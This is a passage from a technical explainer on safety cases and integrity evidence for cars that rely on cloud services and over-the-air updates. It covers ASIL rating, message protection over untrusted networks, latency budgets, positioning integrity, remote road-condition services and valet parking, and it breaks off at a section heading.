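# Evidence of system integrity for vehicles that depend on cloud services and online feature updates

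## What a safety case assumes, and what remote services and updates change

Cars now depend on software that manufacturers can replace after sale, and some functions also depend on computers outside the car. A single vehicle may contain more than a hundred electronic control units (ECUs), the computers that run its engine, brakes, lights and displays. It also exchanges data over a mobile connection with the back end, meaning the servers of the manufacturer or fleet operator, including any cloud computing they rent. Software changes sent over the same connection are called over-the-air updates. *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* (Liotou, Tzelalidou and Christodoulou, 2026) describes manufacturers using these updates to deliver security patches and to add new features after purchase.

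Before selling a vehicle, a manufacturer has to show that it is safe enough, usually with a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers have traditionally written it for one vehicle design with one set of software, all inside the car. Remote services place some of the software outside the car, and updates change the software, so engineers need new grounds for believing that the changed vehicle is still safe.

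### Hazards, safe states and two standards

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes when it predicts a collision and the driver has not reacted. It has two obvious hazards, or potential sources of harm, which Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) call the missed pedestrian and ghost braking (braking for something that is not there) in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. They published the whole safety case for the machine-learning component of their system SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian AEB that runs only in a simulator.

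A safety function keeps the risk from a hazard low. AEB is a safety function, and so is a monitor that switches AEB off when the radar signal becomes implausible. Switching AEB off puts the system into a safe state, an operating mode without unreasonable risk after a failure. A system can have several safe states for different degrees of failure. *Hazard and Safety Analysis of Automated Transit Bus Applications* (Becker, Nasser and Brewer, 2020) outlines them for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. If one of several distance sensors fails, the system continues below a lower speed limit; if all of them fail, it shuts down and hands control to the driver. A driverless vehicle has no driver to take over, so it needs a minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state that it should reach when it cannot continue safely.

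ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), known as ISO 26262, covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design is inadequate. Ghost braking can fall under either standard, depending on its cause. ISO 26262 applies if a short circuit in the radar triggers it, and ISO 21448 applies if the camera software mistakes a shadow for a person, because no component has failed.

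The two also set their targets differently. ISO 26262 grades hazards on a scale of rigour, which the next few paragraphs work through. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023) notes that ISO 21448 analysis takes over the list of hazards and leaves the grades behind. One alternative is a measured rate. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) works through the case of unintended braking, using human drivers as the benchmark. Let M be the distance that all vehicles travel in a year and A the number of rear-end collisions in that year. The average distance between such collisions is then

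B = M / A

and the AEB may brake without cause no more than once per distance B. With invented figures of 600 billion kilometres and 200,000 collisions, B comes to 3 million kilometres. The benchmark errs on the strict side, because most false braking does not end in a collision.

### How one hazard gets its ASIL

The ISO 26262 grade is the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A, the least strict, to D. It fixes how much rigour a safety requirement needs in design and testing. Analysts first combine the hazard with a driving situation, then rate three things:

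- severity, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries)
- exposure, the likelihood of being in that situation, from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability)
- controllability, from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control)

ISO 26262 gives the ASIL in a table, but *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) reduces the table to a sum of the hazard's severity, exposure and controllability numbers. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. If the total is 6 or less, or any of the three numbers is zero, the hazard gets no ASIL and the manufacturer's ordinary quality management is enough.

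If a car ghost-brakes at motorway speed with another car close behind, the resulting rear-end crash can kill, so severity is S3. The driver has almost no chance to counteract a sudden full brake application, so controllability is C3. If the analyst rates close following as medium probability (E3), the sum is 9 and the hazard gets ASIL C. Choosing E4 would give ASIL D. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (Abbaspour, Arab and Mousavi, 2024) also gives a grade of C, based on ratings that a language model proposed and safety engineers corrected. Becker and colleagues arrived at C for excessive braking by a bus's AEB.

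Analysts disagree more about missed obstacles. Abbaspour and colleagues list ASIL D for an AEB that fails to brake. Becker and colleagues give ASIL C for the loss of AEB braking on a bus, partly because a trained driver is at the wheel and the ordinary brake pedal still works. Borg and colleagues assign no ASIL but rate controllability as high, since the driver can brake. At maximum severity and exposure, controllability class C3 gives ASIL D, C2 gives ASIL C and C1 gives ASIL B, so analysts' different views of the driver could account for the whole spread.

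An update can raise the ASIL a hazard requires without changing the code involved. If a new feature lets the driver look away from the road, failures in the unchanged braking code become harder for the driver to control, and a hazard that was rated ASIL B may need ASIL D.

### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case needs a form that a reviewer can check. In the claims-argument-evidence notation that Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) use for autonomous systems, a claim is an assertion about the system, evidence is the factual material, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Goal Structuring Notation, the other common format, draws much the same thing as a tree of goals, strategies and evidence. For SMIRK, a cut-down version reads:

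- Claim: the car starts emergency braking if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.
- Argument: the "if" fails when the system misses a pedestrian and the "only if" fails when it brakes for a ghost, so a case that deals with both hazards supports the claim.
- Evidence on missed pedestrians: test results showing a miss rate of no more than 7% within 50 metres, for objects that the radar puts less than four seconds from collision.
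- Evidence on ghost braking: test results showing no more than 0.1% false positives per image within 80 metres.

A 7% miss rate is less alarming than it sounds because it applies to single images, and the camera supplies ten a second. A further requirement covers repeated misses. In 99% of five-image sequences, the component may miss a pedestrian in at most one image. The full case for this one component on simulated country roads draws on 34 separate documents and data sets.

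Bloomfield and colleagues add defeaters, explicit reasons for doubting a claim or the step that leads to it, to the notation. Borg's team supplied one against their own work, reporting that synthetic training data limits the validity of the negative examples, the things that are not pedestrians. Another defeater applies to any safety case for a car that takes updates, because the car may not be running the software that was tested.

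### Two meanings of integrity

That doubt concerns software integrity, the property that software or data is authentic, complete and unaltered. Safety integrity is the confidence that a safety function will work when needed, and a function's ASIL indicates how much of this confidence it requires. Security and safety engineers both shorten their term to "integrity", so the two are easy to confuse.

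Software integrity and safety integrity can each hold without the other. A manufacturer may sign an update, and every car may check the signature and install the file without error, but the new code may still make the cars brake for shadows under bridges. Software integrity is then intact, but safety integrity is poor. The reverse happens when a warning message from a server arrives corrupted and the receiving ECU detects the corruption, discards the message and relies on the car's own sensors, so the safety function still works despite the loss of data integrity.

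Test results for a software file apply to a car only if the car runs that file. A safety case for an updatable car therefore needs both the test results and evidence that the car runs the tested file.

### What the car does with a remote service

A vehicle's behaviour depends more on some remote services than on others, so it helps to group them by how the vehicle uses their responses.

Some remote services supply information, such as map changes or a warning of ice ahead, which the car combines with its own sensor readings. Fraunhofer's *Cloud-based systems face safety and efficiency challenges* gives the example of a cloud service that extends the range of a car's sensors, and holds that it must be as reliable and prompt as onboard sensors. How strict this requirement needs to be depends on how the car uses the service. Losing the service does little harm if the car only uses it to slow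 down earlier, but a false report of a clear road beyond a bend is a hazard if the car drives faster because of it.

Other services determine whether a function may run at all, for instance whether a driverless car may operate in the current weather. A wrong refusal leaves passengers waiting, while a wrong approval lets the car drive in conditions where nobody has evidence that it is safe.

In a decision service, the back end or a person working there chooses what the car should do, such as which way to go around a blocked lane, and the car carries out the manoeuvre under its own control. The car can still reject an instruction that would make it hit something it detects.

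Direct control leaves the least to the vehicle, because an outside computer or person sends the steering, braking or speed commands. Depots suit driving that relies heavily on outside equipment, because they are fenced and speeds are low. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026) applies four guide words (loss of function, more than intended, less than intended, intermittent) to each function required in a depot and derives eight hazards. The same guide words can also describe failures of a remote brake command, which may not arrive, may be too strong or too weak, or may cut in and out.

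### What an update changes

Updates also differ in purpose, and an update's size in bytes doesn't reliably indicate its effect on safety. A security patch fixes a vulnerability and should not change driving behaviour, though it may alter timing. A defect fix deliberately changes behaviour to match what the safety case already described.

An update can change a parameter's value without changing any code. ISO 26262 calls such values calibration data, and they can matter as much as code. The depot analysis rates the impact of a collision as low below 10 miles per hour and potentially life-threatening at 25, so an update that only raised the speed limit would call for a new risk assessment.

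A new feature adds behaviour that the original hazard analysis did not cover. A replacement learned model, such as a retrained pedestrian detector, may keep the same purpose and interface but make errors in different situations. It may also take longer to run and delay the planning software that needs its output. A change made only on the server may alter the car's behaviour as soon as the server restarts, even though the car receives no new software.

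### The three assumptions

A conventional safety case rests on a fixed configuration, a known system boundary, and evidence that is complete at release.

Fixed configuration means that the argument describes one combination of hardware, software versions and settings. ISO provides for change by defining a "baseline" as an approved version from which further changes start, and by requiring a tailored repeat of the safety work for alterations to an existing system. Each new version then becomes a fixed configuration as well.

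A known boundary means engineers can list what belongs to the system and what lies outside it. ISO 26262 applies to systems "installed in series production road vehicles", so it does not cover a rented data centre. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2026), a draft of the part on supporting processes that went to ballot on 14 October 2026, keeps that wording. However, the draft also specifies a process for interfacing applications outside the standard's scope, which gives engineers a starting point.

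People expect evidence to be complete at release partly because of how ISO 26262 defines a safety case and partly out of habit. The definition, reproduced in the Korean glossary *ISO 26262 용어*, refers to evidence from activities "during development". In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2025) find that car makers widely treat the safety argument as a final task just before release, although ISO 26262 allows engineers to return to earlier steps. Loba and colleagues want the argument to develop alongside the design and to continue after the vehicle is on the road.

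The table sets out what each class does to the three assumptions.

| Class | Fixed configuration | Known boundary | Evidence complete at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information service | Fails if the operator can change the service separately | Fails: an input comes from outside the car | Fails for data that age, such as maps |
| Permission service | Fails: the server's current rules determine which functions run | Fails: the limits of use sit outside the car | Fails when the rules change |
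| Decision service | Fails if software or staff procedures change | Fails: part of the reasoning happens elsewhere | Fails for situations new to the back end |
| Direct control | Fails if the controlling software changes | Fails: the control loop runs through the network | Fails: delay varies with place and load |
| Security patch | Fails | Holds | Fails for timing and for any behaviour the patch touches |
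| Defect fix | Fails | Holds | Fails: the original tests had missed the defect |
| Retuned parameter | Fails, although the code is the same | Holds | Fails for results that depended on the old value |
| New feature | Fails | Fails if the feature needs a new remote service | Fails: the hazard analysis has gaps |
| Replaced learned model | Fails | Holds | Fails for the model's performance as a whole |
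| Server-only change | Fails, with no new version number in the car | Had already failed | Fails for every connected car |

Every update changes the configuration that the safety case assumes is fixed. By itself, this is the most manageable entry in the table, because a manufacturer can treat the new version as a new product and redo the case. Frequent updates make that difficult. *DevOps Safety*, a position paper by Cassel, Beckman and colleagues from Scania, Magna, Einride, other Swedish firms and the university KTH, points out that each release of new or changed functions needs its own assurance and that much of the analysis is still manual. The paper estimates that combining frequent releases with traditional safety methods would mean lead times of many months at best and years at worst.

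A broken boundary is harder to repair because the manufacturer may not control what lies on the other side. It can ask the service's operator for a contract, meaning a guarantee that holds under stated assumptions, but it cannot inspect a rented server as it would a brake controller. Server-only changes are the hardest to manage, because a faulty one can reach every connected car within minutes without changing the software record in any of them. Updates installed on the car can be released to the fleet in stages, and each car keeps a record of what it installed.

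## Setting and proving integrity for functions split between car and cloud

Suppose a car brakes hard just beyond a bend on a motorway. It reports this to a server over the mobile network, and the server identifies approaching cars and warns them before their drivers can see the danger. The function depends on the braking car's sensors, the uplink, the server, the downlink and the receiving car. Engineers have to set an ASIL for the whole function. They must also decide what each part must contribute and how to show that it does.

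### From the hazard to each link

*Safety Treatment in Connected and Automated Driving Functions Report* (2021) was published by 5GAA, an association of car makers, telecoms companies and their suppliers. It covers a closely related function, an emergency brake warning that one car sends directly to another by radio. Sending the warning through a server adds links between the cars, but the hazards for the receiving car stay the same.

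If a warning fails to arrive, the driver brakes late and may hit the car in front. If a false warning arrives, the driver brakes hard unnecessarily and may be hit from behind. 5GAA rated the missing warning between ordinary quality management and ASIL B, and the false warning between ASIL C and ASIL D. Both crashes are about equally severe and equally hard to avoid, so the difference in ratings comes from exposure. A missing warning matters only when somebody ahead is braking hard, which a driver encounters a few times a year at most, while a false warning can arrive at any moment in busy traffic.

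5GAA narrowed the range by examining one fault. In the European message format, a traffic-jam notice and an emergency brake warning are nearly identical apart from a cause code, so a corrupted code could turn the notice into the warning. 5GAA arrived at ASIL B if the message only alerts the driver, and at ASIL C if the car may brake by itself when the driver fails to respond. The integrity required of every earlier link in the chain therefore depends on how the receiving car reacts. If a manufacturer adds automatic braking in an update, it raises the ASIL for senders and servers that it may not own.

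Extending these requirements to a route through a server gives roughly the following allocation.

| Link | What safety requires of it | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Braking car | Report only real emergency braking, with the correct time and position | A faulty sensor triggers a report |
| Uplink | Deliver in time; the server must be able to detect any fault | The cause code changes on the way |
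| Server | Match the event to the right road and direction, and delete it when it ends | Cars on the opposite carriageway receive the warning |
| Downlink | Deliver in time; the receiving car must be able to detect any fault | An old warning arrives a second time |
| Receiving car | Check the message and its age, know its own position, and limit its reaction | The car brakes for a hazard it has already passed |

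For the braking car, 5GAA considers a simple monitor with its own accelerometer, which tests whether a report is plausible. The monitor can sit in front of the radio software, where it stops every implausible report but misses errors that the radio software introduces. It can instead check what the car transmits, which catches errors from any part of the car, but only after at least one false report has gone out. A monitor on the server's output has the same trade-off.

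### Why the cloud rarely carries an ASIL

To claim an ASIL for a server, a developer needs hardware failure rates, evidence of how the operating system was designed and tested, and control over changes to both. A cloud provider rents out general-purpose machines, shares them among customers and updates them on its own schedule. It has little reason to rebuild its business around car makers. 5GAA gives similar technical and commercial reasons why mobile networks are not developed to an ASIL. *Dependable and Efficient Cloud-Based Safety-Critical Applications by Example of Automated Valet Parking* (Drabek, Shekhada and colleagues, 2021) treats the use of non-safe servers and networks as unavoidable.

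IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, allows two ways of handling the network. In a closed channel, engineers develop every part of the connection to a safety standard. In an open channel, some parts are not developed to a safety standard, so the equipment at the two ends has to detect whatever goes wrong between them. 5GAA found a closed channel very difficult in practice for a mobile network and preferred the open one.

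An open channel only deals with transport, but the server also performs calculations. Engineers can either develop the service to an integrity level or treat it as untrusted and check its output in the car.

A cloud service can be developed to an integrity level without certifying a data centre. Two separate machines can run the same calculation and compare results, or a small, rigorously developed program can check the output of a larger one before it leaves the server. The car can then act on events its own sensors cannot detect, but the source data and every later change to the service need the same treatment as the server.

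Checking in the car relies on ASIL decomposition, an ISO 26262 rule that lets engineers divide a requirement between two sufficiently independent elements. In the extreme case, the check in the car takes on the full ASIL C requirement and the service needs only ordinary quality management. This is much cheaper for the service operator, but the car's radar cannot detect hazards around the bend either. 5GAA points out that a car that waits for its own sensors to confirm a warning loses much of the warning's benefit. Reports from other cars could confirm it sooner, if any suitably equipped cars are nearby. Earlier messages from the same sender are weaker evidence, because a single positioning fault could make all of them wrong.

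A compromise is to limit how the car responds to an unconfirmed warning. The car might alert the driver and ease off the accelerator at once, but brake hard only after its own sensors detect an obstacle. A false warning then does little harm, but the car brakes hard later in a real emergency.

That compromise fails when remote data let the car drive less cautiously. In an example from Fraunhofer, a car can drive safely at 80 km/h on its own sensors and at 130 km/h while a cloud service supplies reliable data from roadside cameras. At 130 km/h the car has no adequate check of its own because its sensors are only good enough for 80 km/h, so either the service has to supply the missing integrity or the car has to slow down.

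### Protecting a message across an untrusted network

In end-to-end protection, safety-related software at the sending end adds check data, such as a checksum, before the message enters the untrusted network, and safety-related software in the car verifies the check data after the message leaves the network. If an ordinary communication unit adds the checksum instead, it may calculate a valid one for data that its own memory has already corrupted.

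| Protection | What the receiver does | Faults it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Checksum, a short number calculated from the content | Recalculates it and compares | Accidental corruption |
| Counter | Checks that the number has risen by one | Lost, repeated or reordered messages |
| Sender identity with a digital signature | Checks the name and verifies the signature | Messages from the wrong sender, forgery and deliberate changes |
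| Timestamp | Compares it with its own clock | Delayed messages |
| Timeout | Measures the time since the last valid message | Silence or a blocked connection |

5GAA takes its ratings of these measures from ISO 26262. Redundant information (such as a checksum), a counter and a timeout each detect a medium share of faults on their own, and together they detect a high share.

The car needs timestamps as well as a timeout. If a congested server delays every message by five seconds, the messages still arrive at regular intervals and with their counters in order, so only the timestamps reveal the delay. A timeout also works only if messages are sent regularly. If a service transmits only when it knows of a hazard, the car cannot tell whether there is no hazard to report or the connection has failed. The service therefore has to keep sending messages even when it has no hazard to report.

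A checksum does not protect against an attacker, who can change the content and calculate a new checksum. Creating a digital signature requires a secret key, so a signature can detect both accidental and deliberate changes. 5GAA considers a separate checksum unnecessary when a message already carries a 256-bit signature, but notes that including one lets engineers design the safety and security functions separately.

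How good does a checksum have to be? The rate of undetected errors is

R = n × p × q

where n is the number of messages per hour, p the fraction that arrive corrupted and q the fraction of corrupted messages that the checksum misses. Suppose a service sends ten messages a second, or 36,000 an hour, and one in 1,000 arrives corrupted. If the corruption is random, a 32-bit checksum misses about one corrupted message in 2³², or 4.3 billion. Then

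R = 36,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/2³² ≈ 8 × 10⁻⁹ per hour

This means one undetected error in about 120 million hours for a single car, or roughly one every four months in a fleet of a million cars that each drive for an hour a day.

*Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) gives the ASIL D target as no more than 10⁻⁸ residual hardware failures per hour. Communication errors in the example would alone use up more than 80% of that, leaving very little for the sensors, processors and brakes. Designers of industrial safety networks commonly allot communication 1% of the target, which here is 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. The example's rate is about 84 times that. The ASIL C target is ten times looser, but the example's rate is still about eight times a 1% share.

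Engineers could meet the ASIL D share by showing that no more than one message in 84,000 is corrupted when it reaches the checksum. Mobile networks discard most damaged data before delivery, but relying on this requires evidence about equipment that the open-channel approach was meant to leave out of the argument. It is easier to use a longer checksum, since with 64 bits and the same assumptions the rate falls to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ per hour.

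q is the weak point of the calculation because real corruption is not always random. 5GAA cites an analysis of in-car Ethernet in which good 32-bit checksums satisfy ASIL D for four-kilobyte blocks. These checksums do better than chance against small errors, catching every error of up to five flipped bits. A short cable in a car produces few errors larger than that, but a software fault on a server can corrupt a whole message.

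### How old a warning may be

At 130 km/h, a car gets 36 metres closer to a hazard with each second of delay. A data-age budget divides the permitted delay among the links. The figures below are invented to show the form of such a budget.

| Stage | Time allowed | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the braking and preparing the report | 0.1 s | 3.6 m |
| Uplink | 0.2 s | 7.2 m |
| Server | 0.4 s | 14.4 m |
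| Downlink | 0.2 s | 7.2 m |
| Checks in the receiving car | 0.1 s | 3.6 m |
| Total | 1.0 s | 36 m |

If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car travels another 54 metres, and braking at 6 m/s² takes a further 108 metres. The car needs 198 metres in all. The same calculation also shows how old a warning can be and still prevent a crash. If the car is 300 metres away when the hazard appears, reaction and braking leave 138 metres, which allows a delay of 3.8 seconds. An older warning may still make the impact less severe, but developers cannot claim in the safety case that it will prevent a crash.

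The budget applies to a stationary hazard. If the hazard is a car coming the wrong way at the same speed, each second of delay closes the gap by 72 metres instead of 36. Requirements that 5GAA reproduces for the direct radio link are much tighter than the invented budget, allowing 120 milliseconds, with 99.99% of messages delivered, for a car travelling at 50 metres per second. That car would travel 6 metres in 120 milliseconds, but 50 metres if a cloud route took a full second.

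The evidence for a time budget has to cover slow messages, since a server can average 0.4 seconds and still occasionally take ten. It also has to cover clock errors, because a car calculates a message's age by subtracting the sender's timestamp from its own time. A clock error of half a second makes that age wrong by half a second. *Automated Valet Parking Systems*, from the German car industry association VDA, requires each car to have a dedicated safety clock and the parking system to measure how far that clock differs from its own. The parking system requests the car's time and measures how long the reply takes. If the exchange takes 40 milliseconds, the car may have read its clock at any point during it, so a cautious engineer subtracts that uncertainty from the budget.

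A budget can also be wrong because of an arithmetic error. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* requires a van to stop if messages from the depot's computers are more than three seconds late. This limit is based on the van's 10-metre sensor range and a calculation that the van covers 10 metres in three seconds at 15 miles per hour. It actually covers about 20 metres in that time, so by the paper's own reasoning the limit should be about 1.5 seconds, and less once braking distance is included. The van has its own obstacle detection and emergency braking, so the error need not cause a collision, but the timeout gives less protection than its designers intended. For such cases, Drabek and colleagues propose a suitable review question, which is whether a badly chosen value in the requirement could defeat its purpose.

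### Messages that are authentic, punctual and wrong

None of these checks shows whether the message describes the road accurately. For example, a server may place an accident on the wrong carriageway but sign the warning correctly and send it on time with the right counter. Every check then succeeds, because the car received exactly what the server sent.

5GAA regarded this as the main unsolved problem in 2021. No standard or law required senders to meet safety requirements for their data, so a receiving car had to assume that the data was wrong more often than a safety function could tolerate. Message standards attach a confidence interval to values such as position and speed, and the true value must lie inside it at least 95% of the time, but they do not define the period over which to calculate that percentage. Even on a generous reading, this permits an error rate of up to 5%, which is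 far above the failure rates associated with an ASIL.

Accurate data can also mislead. 5GAA's *Safety Treatment in Connected and Automated Driving Functions phase 2* (2025) describes a car that shares data from a sensor fitted for cruise control. The sensor measures distance and speed along the lane well. Its blind spots to the side do not affect cruise control, but they are a serious problem if another car uses the data for lane keeping. Similarly, if a message lists no obstacle in an area, the area may be empty, the sensor may not cover it, or the sender may have shortened the message to save capacity. Messages should therefore distinguish areas observed to be empty from areas that were not observed.

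One remedy is to tell the receiver how far it can trust the data. In 2021, 5GAA compared two ways to do this. A special security certificate could show that a sender's data meet an integrity level such as ASIL B. This needs no new message format, but it allows only one level, and the sender must hold back each message until all its data reach that level. An "ASIL qualifier" on each data field is more flexible, because the sender can lower the rating of its position data when satellite reception is poor, but it requires changes to the message standards. The 2025 report from 5GAA sorts the information by how quickly it changes. Certificates issued when authorities approve a vehicle would cover fixed properties such as sensor capabilities. The sender would use a separate message to announce when it leaves the conditions its sensors were designed for, and would include fast-changing information,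 such as component health, with the data.

These were proposals for standards bodies, and they help most with known weaknesses. A certificate shows how carefully a company developed its software, but carefully developed software can still contain errors. Attestation, a signed report of which software a server has loaded, does not rule out errors either, since the approved software may contain them.

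### Putting a bound on a satellite position

Among remote services, satellite positioning has the most developed methods for dealing with incorrect data. An ordinary receiver is accurate to a few metres, which is too coarse to tell one lane from the next. A correction service uses reference stations at precisely known locations to estimate errors in the satellites' orbits and clocks and errors caused by the atmosphere, then sends corrections to cars.

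*Argument Patterns for Multi-Concern Assurance of Connected Automated Driving Systems* (Warg and Skoglund, 2019) builds part of a safety case around a positioning unit that uses such corrections. A motorway autopilot relies on the unit, and one safety goal is that the autopilot may be activated only on certified roads. With a position error of a few metres, the unit could place the car on a certified motorway when it is on the service road alongside. The paper pairs this goal with a security goal against spoofing, the use of false signals that imitate real ones. It also assumes that the supplier develops the unit before knowing which car will use it, so the car maker needs a further argument that the supplier's assumptions hold in its vehicle.

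Aviation engineers developed four quantities for stating how far such a position can be trusted:

- The alert limit is the largest position error that the function can tolerate.
- The protection level is an upper bound on the current error, which the receiver calculates continuously.
- The integrity risk is the permitted probability that the error exceeds the alert limit without a timely alert.
- The time to alert is the longest permitted delay between the error becoming too large and the function learning of it.

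The car uses the position only while the protection level is below the alert limit. Suppose the alert limit is 1 metre and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.15 metres. The 95% interval is then plus or minus 0.29 metres. A bound that the error exceeds only once in ten million measurements is 5.33 standard deviations, or 0.80 metres, which is within the limit. If poor satellite geometry raises the standard deviation to 0.25 metres, the bound grows to 1.33 metres and the car must stop relying on the position, although 95% of the errors are still below half a metre. The function is therefore available less often, but the risk of a large unnoticed error is stated and very small.

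The service and the car share responsibility for the bound. The service can observe satellite faults and atmospheric disturbances, and must warn of them within the time to alert. Only the car can deal with signals that bounce off a nearby lorry or building, because no reference station receives those reflections. The data-age budget must also include the time to alert. If that time is five seconds, a car at 130 km/h may travel 180 metres on a bad position before it receives an alert.

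Proving the integrity figures is harder than defining them. Real errors include more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts, so providers widen the assumed distribution to cover them. Test drives cannot demonstrate a risk of 10⁻⁷ per hour, because that means one failure in ten million hours on average, or more than 1,100 years. The evidence has to combine long records from the reference stations with an analysis of each way a satellite, a station or the server can fail.

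### The Bosch road-condition service

Road grip has no comparable error model, and the car has little chance to check the server in advance. Bosch's *Operation principle of the predictive road condition services* describes a service that warns automated vehicles of ice, snow and standing water. The service combines weather data with machine learning and a reference fleet. Bosch planned to add connected-car data such as temperature, wiper activity and anti-skid interventions. The vehicle can respond by adapting its driving, taking another route or asking the driver to take over.

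Overestimating friction is far more dangerous than underestimating it. With a friction coefficient of 0.8, typical of good dry tarmac, a car at 130 km/h needs about 83 metres to brake to a stop. With 0.3, a plausible value for packed snow, it needs about 220 metres. If the service reports 0.3 on a dry road, it slows the car unnecessarily, but if it reports 0.8 on a snowy one, the car drives too fast and follows too closely, and can detect the error from its tyres only once it is on the snow.

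Fraunhofer IESE's *Cloud Services for Autonomous Driving* describes how the institute developed a safety concept for this service with Bosch. No standard explained how to develop a cloud service for a motorway autopilot, and security standards for cloud services did not cover road safety. The team first collected the applicable requirements from several standards, then drew up a functional architecture of the whole information flow and analysed each processing step with component fault trees.

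A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. In a component fault tree, each component has its own small tree, and engineers join these trees along the data path. For the event "the car receives a friction value that is too high", the branches might include a failed roadside sensor, a server that mixes old and new readings, a map error that assigns the value to the wrong stretch of road, and corruption on the downlink. Engineers can see from the tree that end-to-end protection would catch the downlink corruption, but that the other causes need separate measures. When a component changes, they can replace its tree and recalculate the rest.

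The team analysed the rented cloud platform separately, derived the safety concept from the results and set out the argument in Goal Structuring Notation. In Fraunhofer IESE's *Safety-Betrachtungen eines Cloud-Dienstes für automatisiertes Fahren*, Bosch's product owner Erik Lesser says the analysis covered the complete chain from the sensors, through various cloud systems, to the vehicles. The institute's published accounts describe the method but omit the ASIL, the failure rates and the measures Bosch adopted. They are good evidence that engineers can apply established safety analysis to a cloud service, but they provide little evidence of how safe this service is.

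### When the building drives the car

Automated valet parking moves more of the safety function out of the car than any warning service does. The driver leaves the car at the entrance, and it parks with nobody inside. ISO (2023) sets requirements for these systems in ISO 23374-1. According to the scope published by BSI, the British standards body, different organisations often supply the vehicle, building and user parts of the system. In type 2 systems, the building's sensors monitor traffic and its computers guide the car.

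VDA specifies the link between car and building for speeds of up to 10 km/h. In type 2.1, the building sends a path and the car's current position, and the car works out its own steering and speed. In type 2.2, the building sends acceleration and curvature values directly to the car's actuators. Type 2.3 adds target positions so that the car follows the path more accurately.

In all three, the specification separates driving from safety. Alongside the driving commands, the building sends a "driving permission" that limits the car's direction, speed and curvature and expires at a set time. According to 5GAA, drive commands repeat every 10 milliseconds and permissions every 100 milliseconds, and a car at 10 km/h moves 28 centimetres between permissions. The car compares its own measurements with the permission and stops if it breaks a limit or if the permission expires. It also stops if the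 expiry time is too far in the future, since such a permission would disable the timeout.

This arrangement keeps the part that needs high integrity small. The path planner can be complex and occasionally wrong, as long as the permission stays correct and the car obeys it. Before driving starts, the car also flashes its indicators in a code so that the building can match the car it detects with the one on the network. This guards against sending a correct permission to the wrong car.

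The permission can still be wrong. If the building's sensors miss a pedestrian, the building may authorise a movement that passes every check in the car. 5GAA rated the hazard of a wrong trajectory among pedestrians as ASIL B because exposure is constant, speed is low and most pedestrians can get out of the way. The car may be unable to check what the building's sensors detect, so the building's system has to be developed to its own integrity level. VDA therefore requires a hazard analysis and a limit on dangerous failures per hour from both the remote operator and the car maker.

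Other designs leave more of the checking in the vehicle. Drabek and colleagues run their parking system in the cloud and divide the car park into blocks. A car may proceed only to the waypoint its current permission covers, and it has a local emergency stop as well as a remote one. The vans in the *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* also have their own obstacle detection. At up to 25 miles per hour among unrestricted pedestrians, that detection needs ASIL B, the depot's sensors and emergency stop need ASIL C, and the radio link needs ASIL A. At under 10 miles per hour, with pedestrians kept out, all of these need only ordinary quality management. Only the van's own speed limiter still needs an ASIL, which makes sense because the other low ratings depend on the van staying slow.

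Moving control into the building can also move legal responsibility. In 2021, 5GAA placed liability for connected functions in general with the maker of the part that triggers the vehicle's action. *Vehicular Cooperative Maneuvers* (2023) reports a different division for type 2 parking in Germany, following a catalogue of requirements that the Federal Motor Transport Authority published in October 2022. If the car maker has met those requirements and an accident still happens while the system is driving, the infrastructure provider is liable.

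## When the remote service is late, missing or overloaded

A car can detect that a remote service has failed by checking the age of the service's messages, but it also needs a planned response. Engineers therefore plan a series of fallbacks, each less dependent on the missing service than the one before, and the safety case needs evidence for all of them.

### Stepping down

Many driverless cars can request help from remote assistance staff, who advise the car but normally do not steer it. Even if the network delivers the request in a fraction of a second, the answer may take ten minutes because all the staff are busy. A connection timeout does not detect this delay, so the car needs a second timer for the answer.

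Fraunhofer's example car, which drives at 130 km/h with data from roadside cameras and at 80 km/h without, illustrates the early steps. When the data stop, the car can continue for a while on the last valid values. How long depends on how fast the measured condition can change. A speed limit may stay valid for days and a friction estimate for minutes, but a report that the lane ahead is empty is out of date within a second or so.

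Next the car slows down. At a comfortable 2 m/s², slowing from 130 to 80 km/h takes seven seconds and 200 metres, and throughout that time the car is driving faster than its own sensors can support. Braking at 5 m/s² cuts this to about three seconds and 80 metres, with some risk of a rear-end collision. Tests at a steady 80 km/h would not cover this interval. For a service that grants permission to drive, the equivalent step is to restrict the area. The car finishes its trip on roads where there is evidence that it operates safely, and accepts no new trips.

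If the car has a driver, it can then hand over control. If the driver needs ten seconds to put down a phone and understand the traffic, a car at 80 km/h travels 222 metres in that time and has to keep driving safely throughout. If nobody responds, or the car has no driver, it must reach a minimal risk condition by itself.

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven operators about their remote staff, including what happens when the link fails. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, answered that if a specialist does not respond "for whatever reason", the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. That covers a slow answer as well as a lost connection. Zoox's reply describes an automated pull-over that works without a connection, and Motional and Nuro promise a safe stop or a safe state if the connection fails. These replies describe designs but include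 no test results. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Markey's office, fairly objects that the companies assume the car can get off the road without the guidance it has just requested.

### When stopping is the hazard

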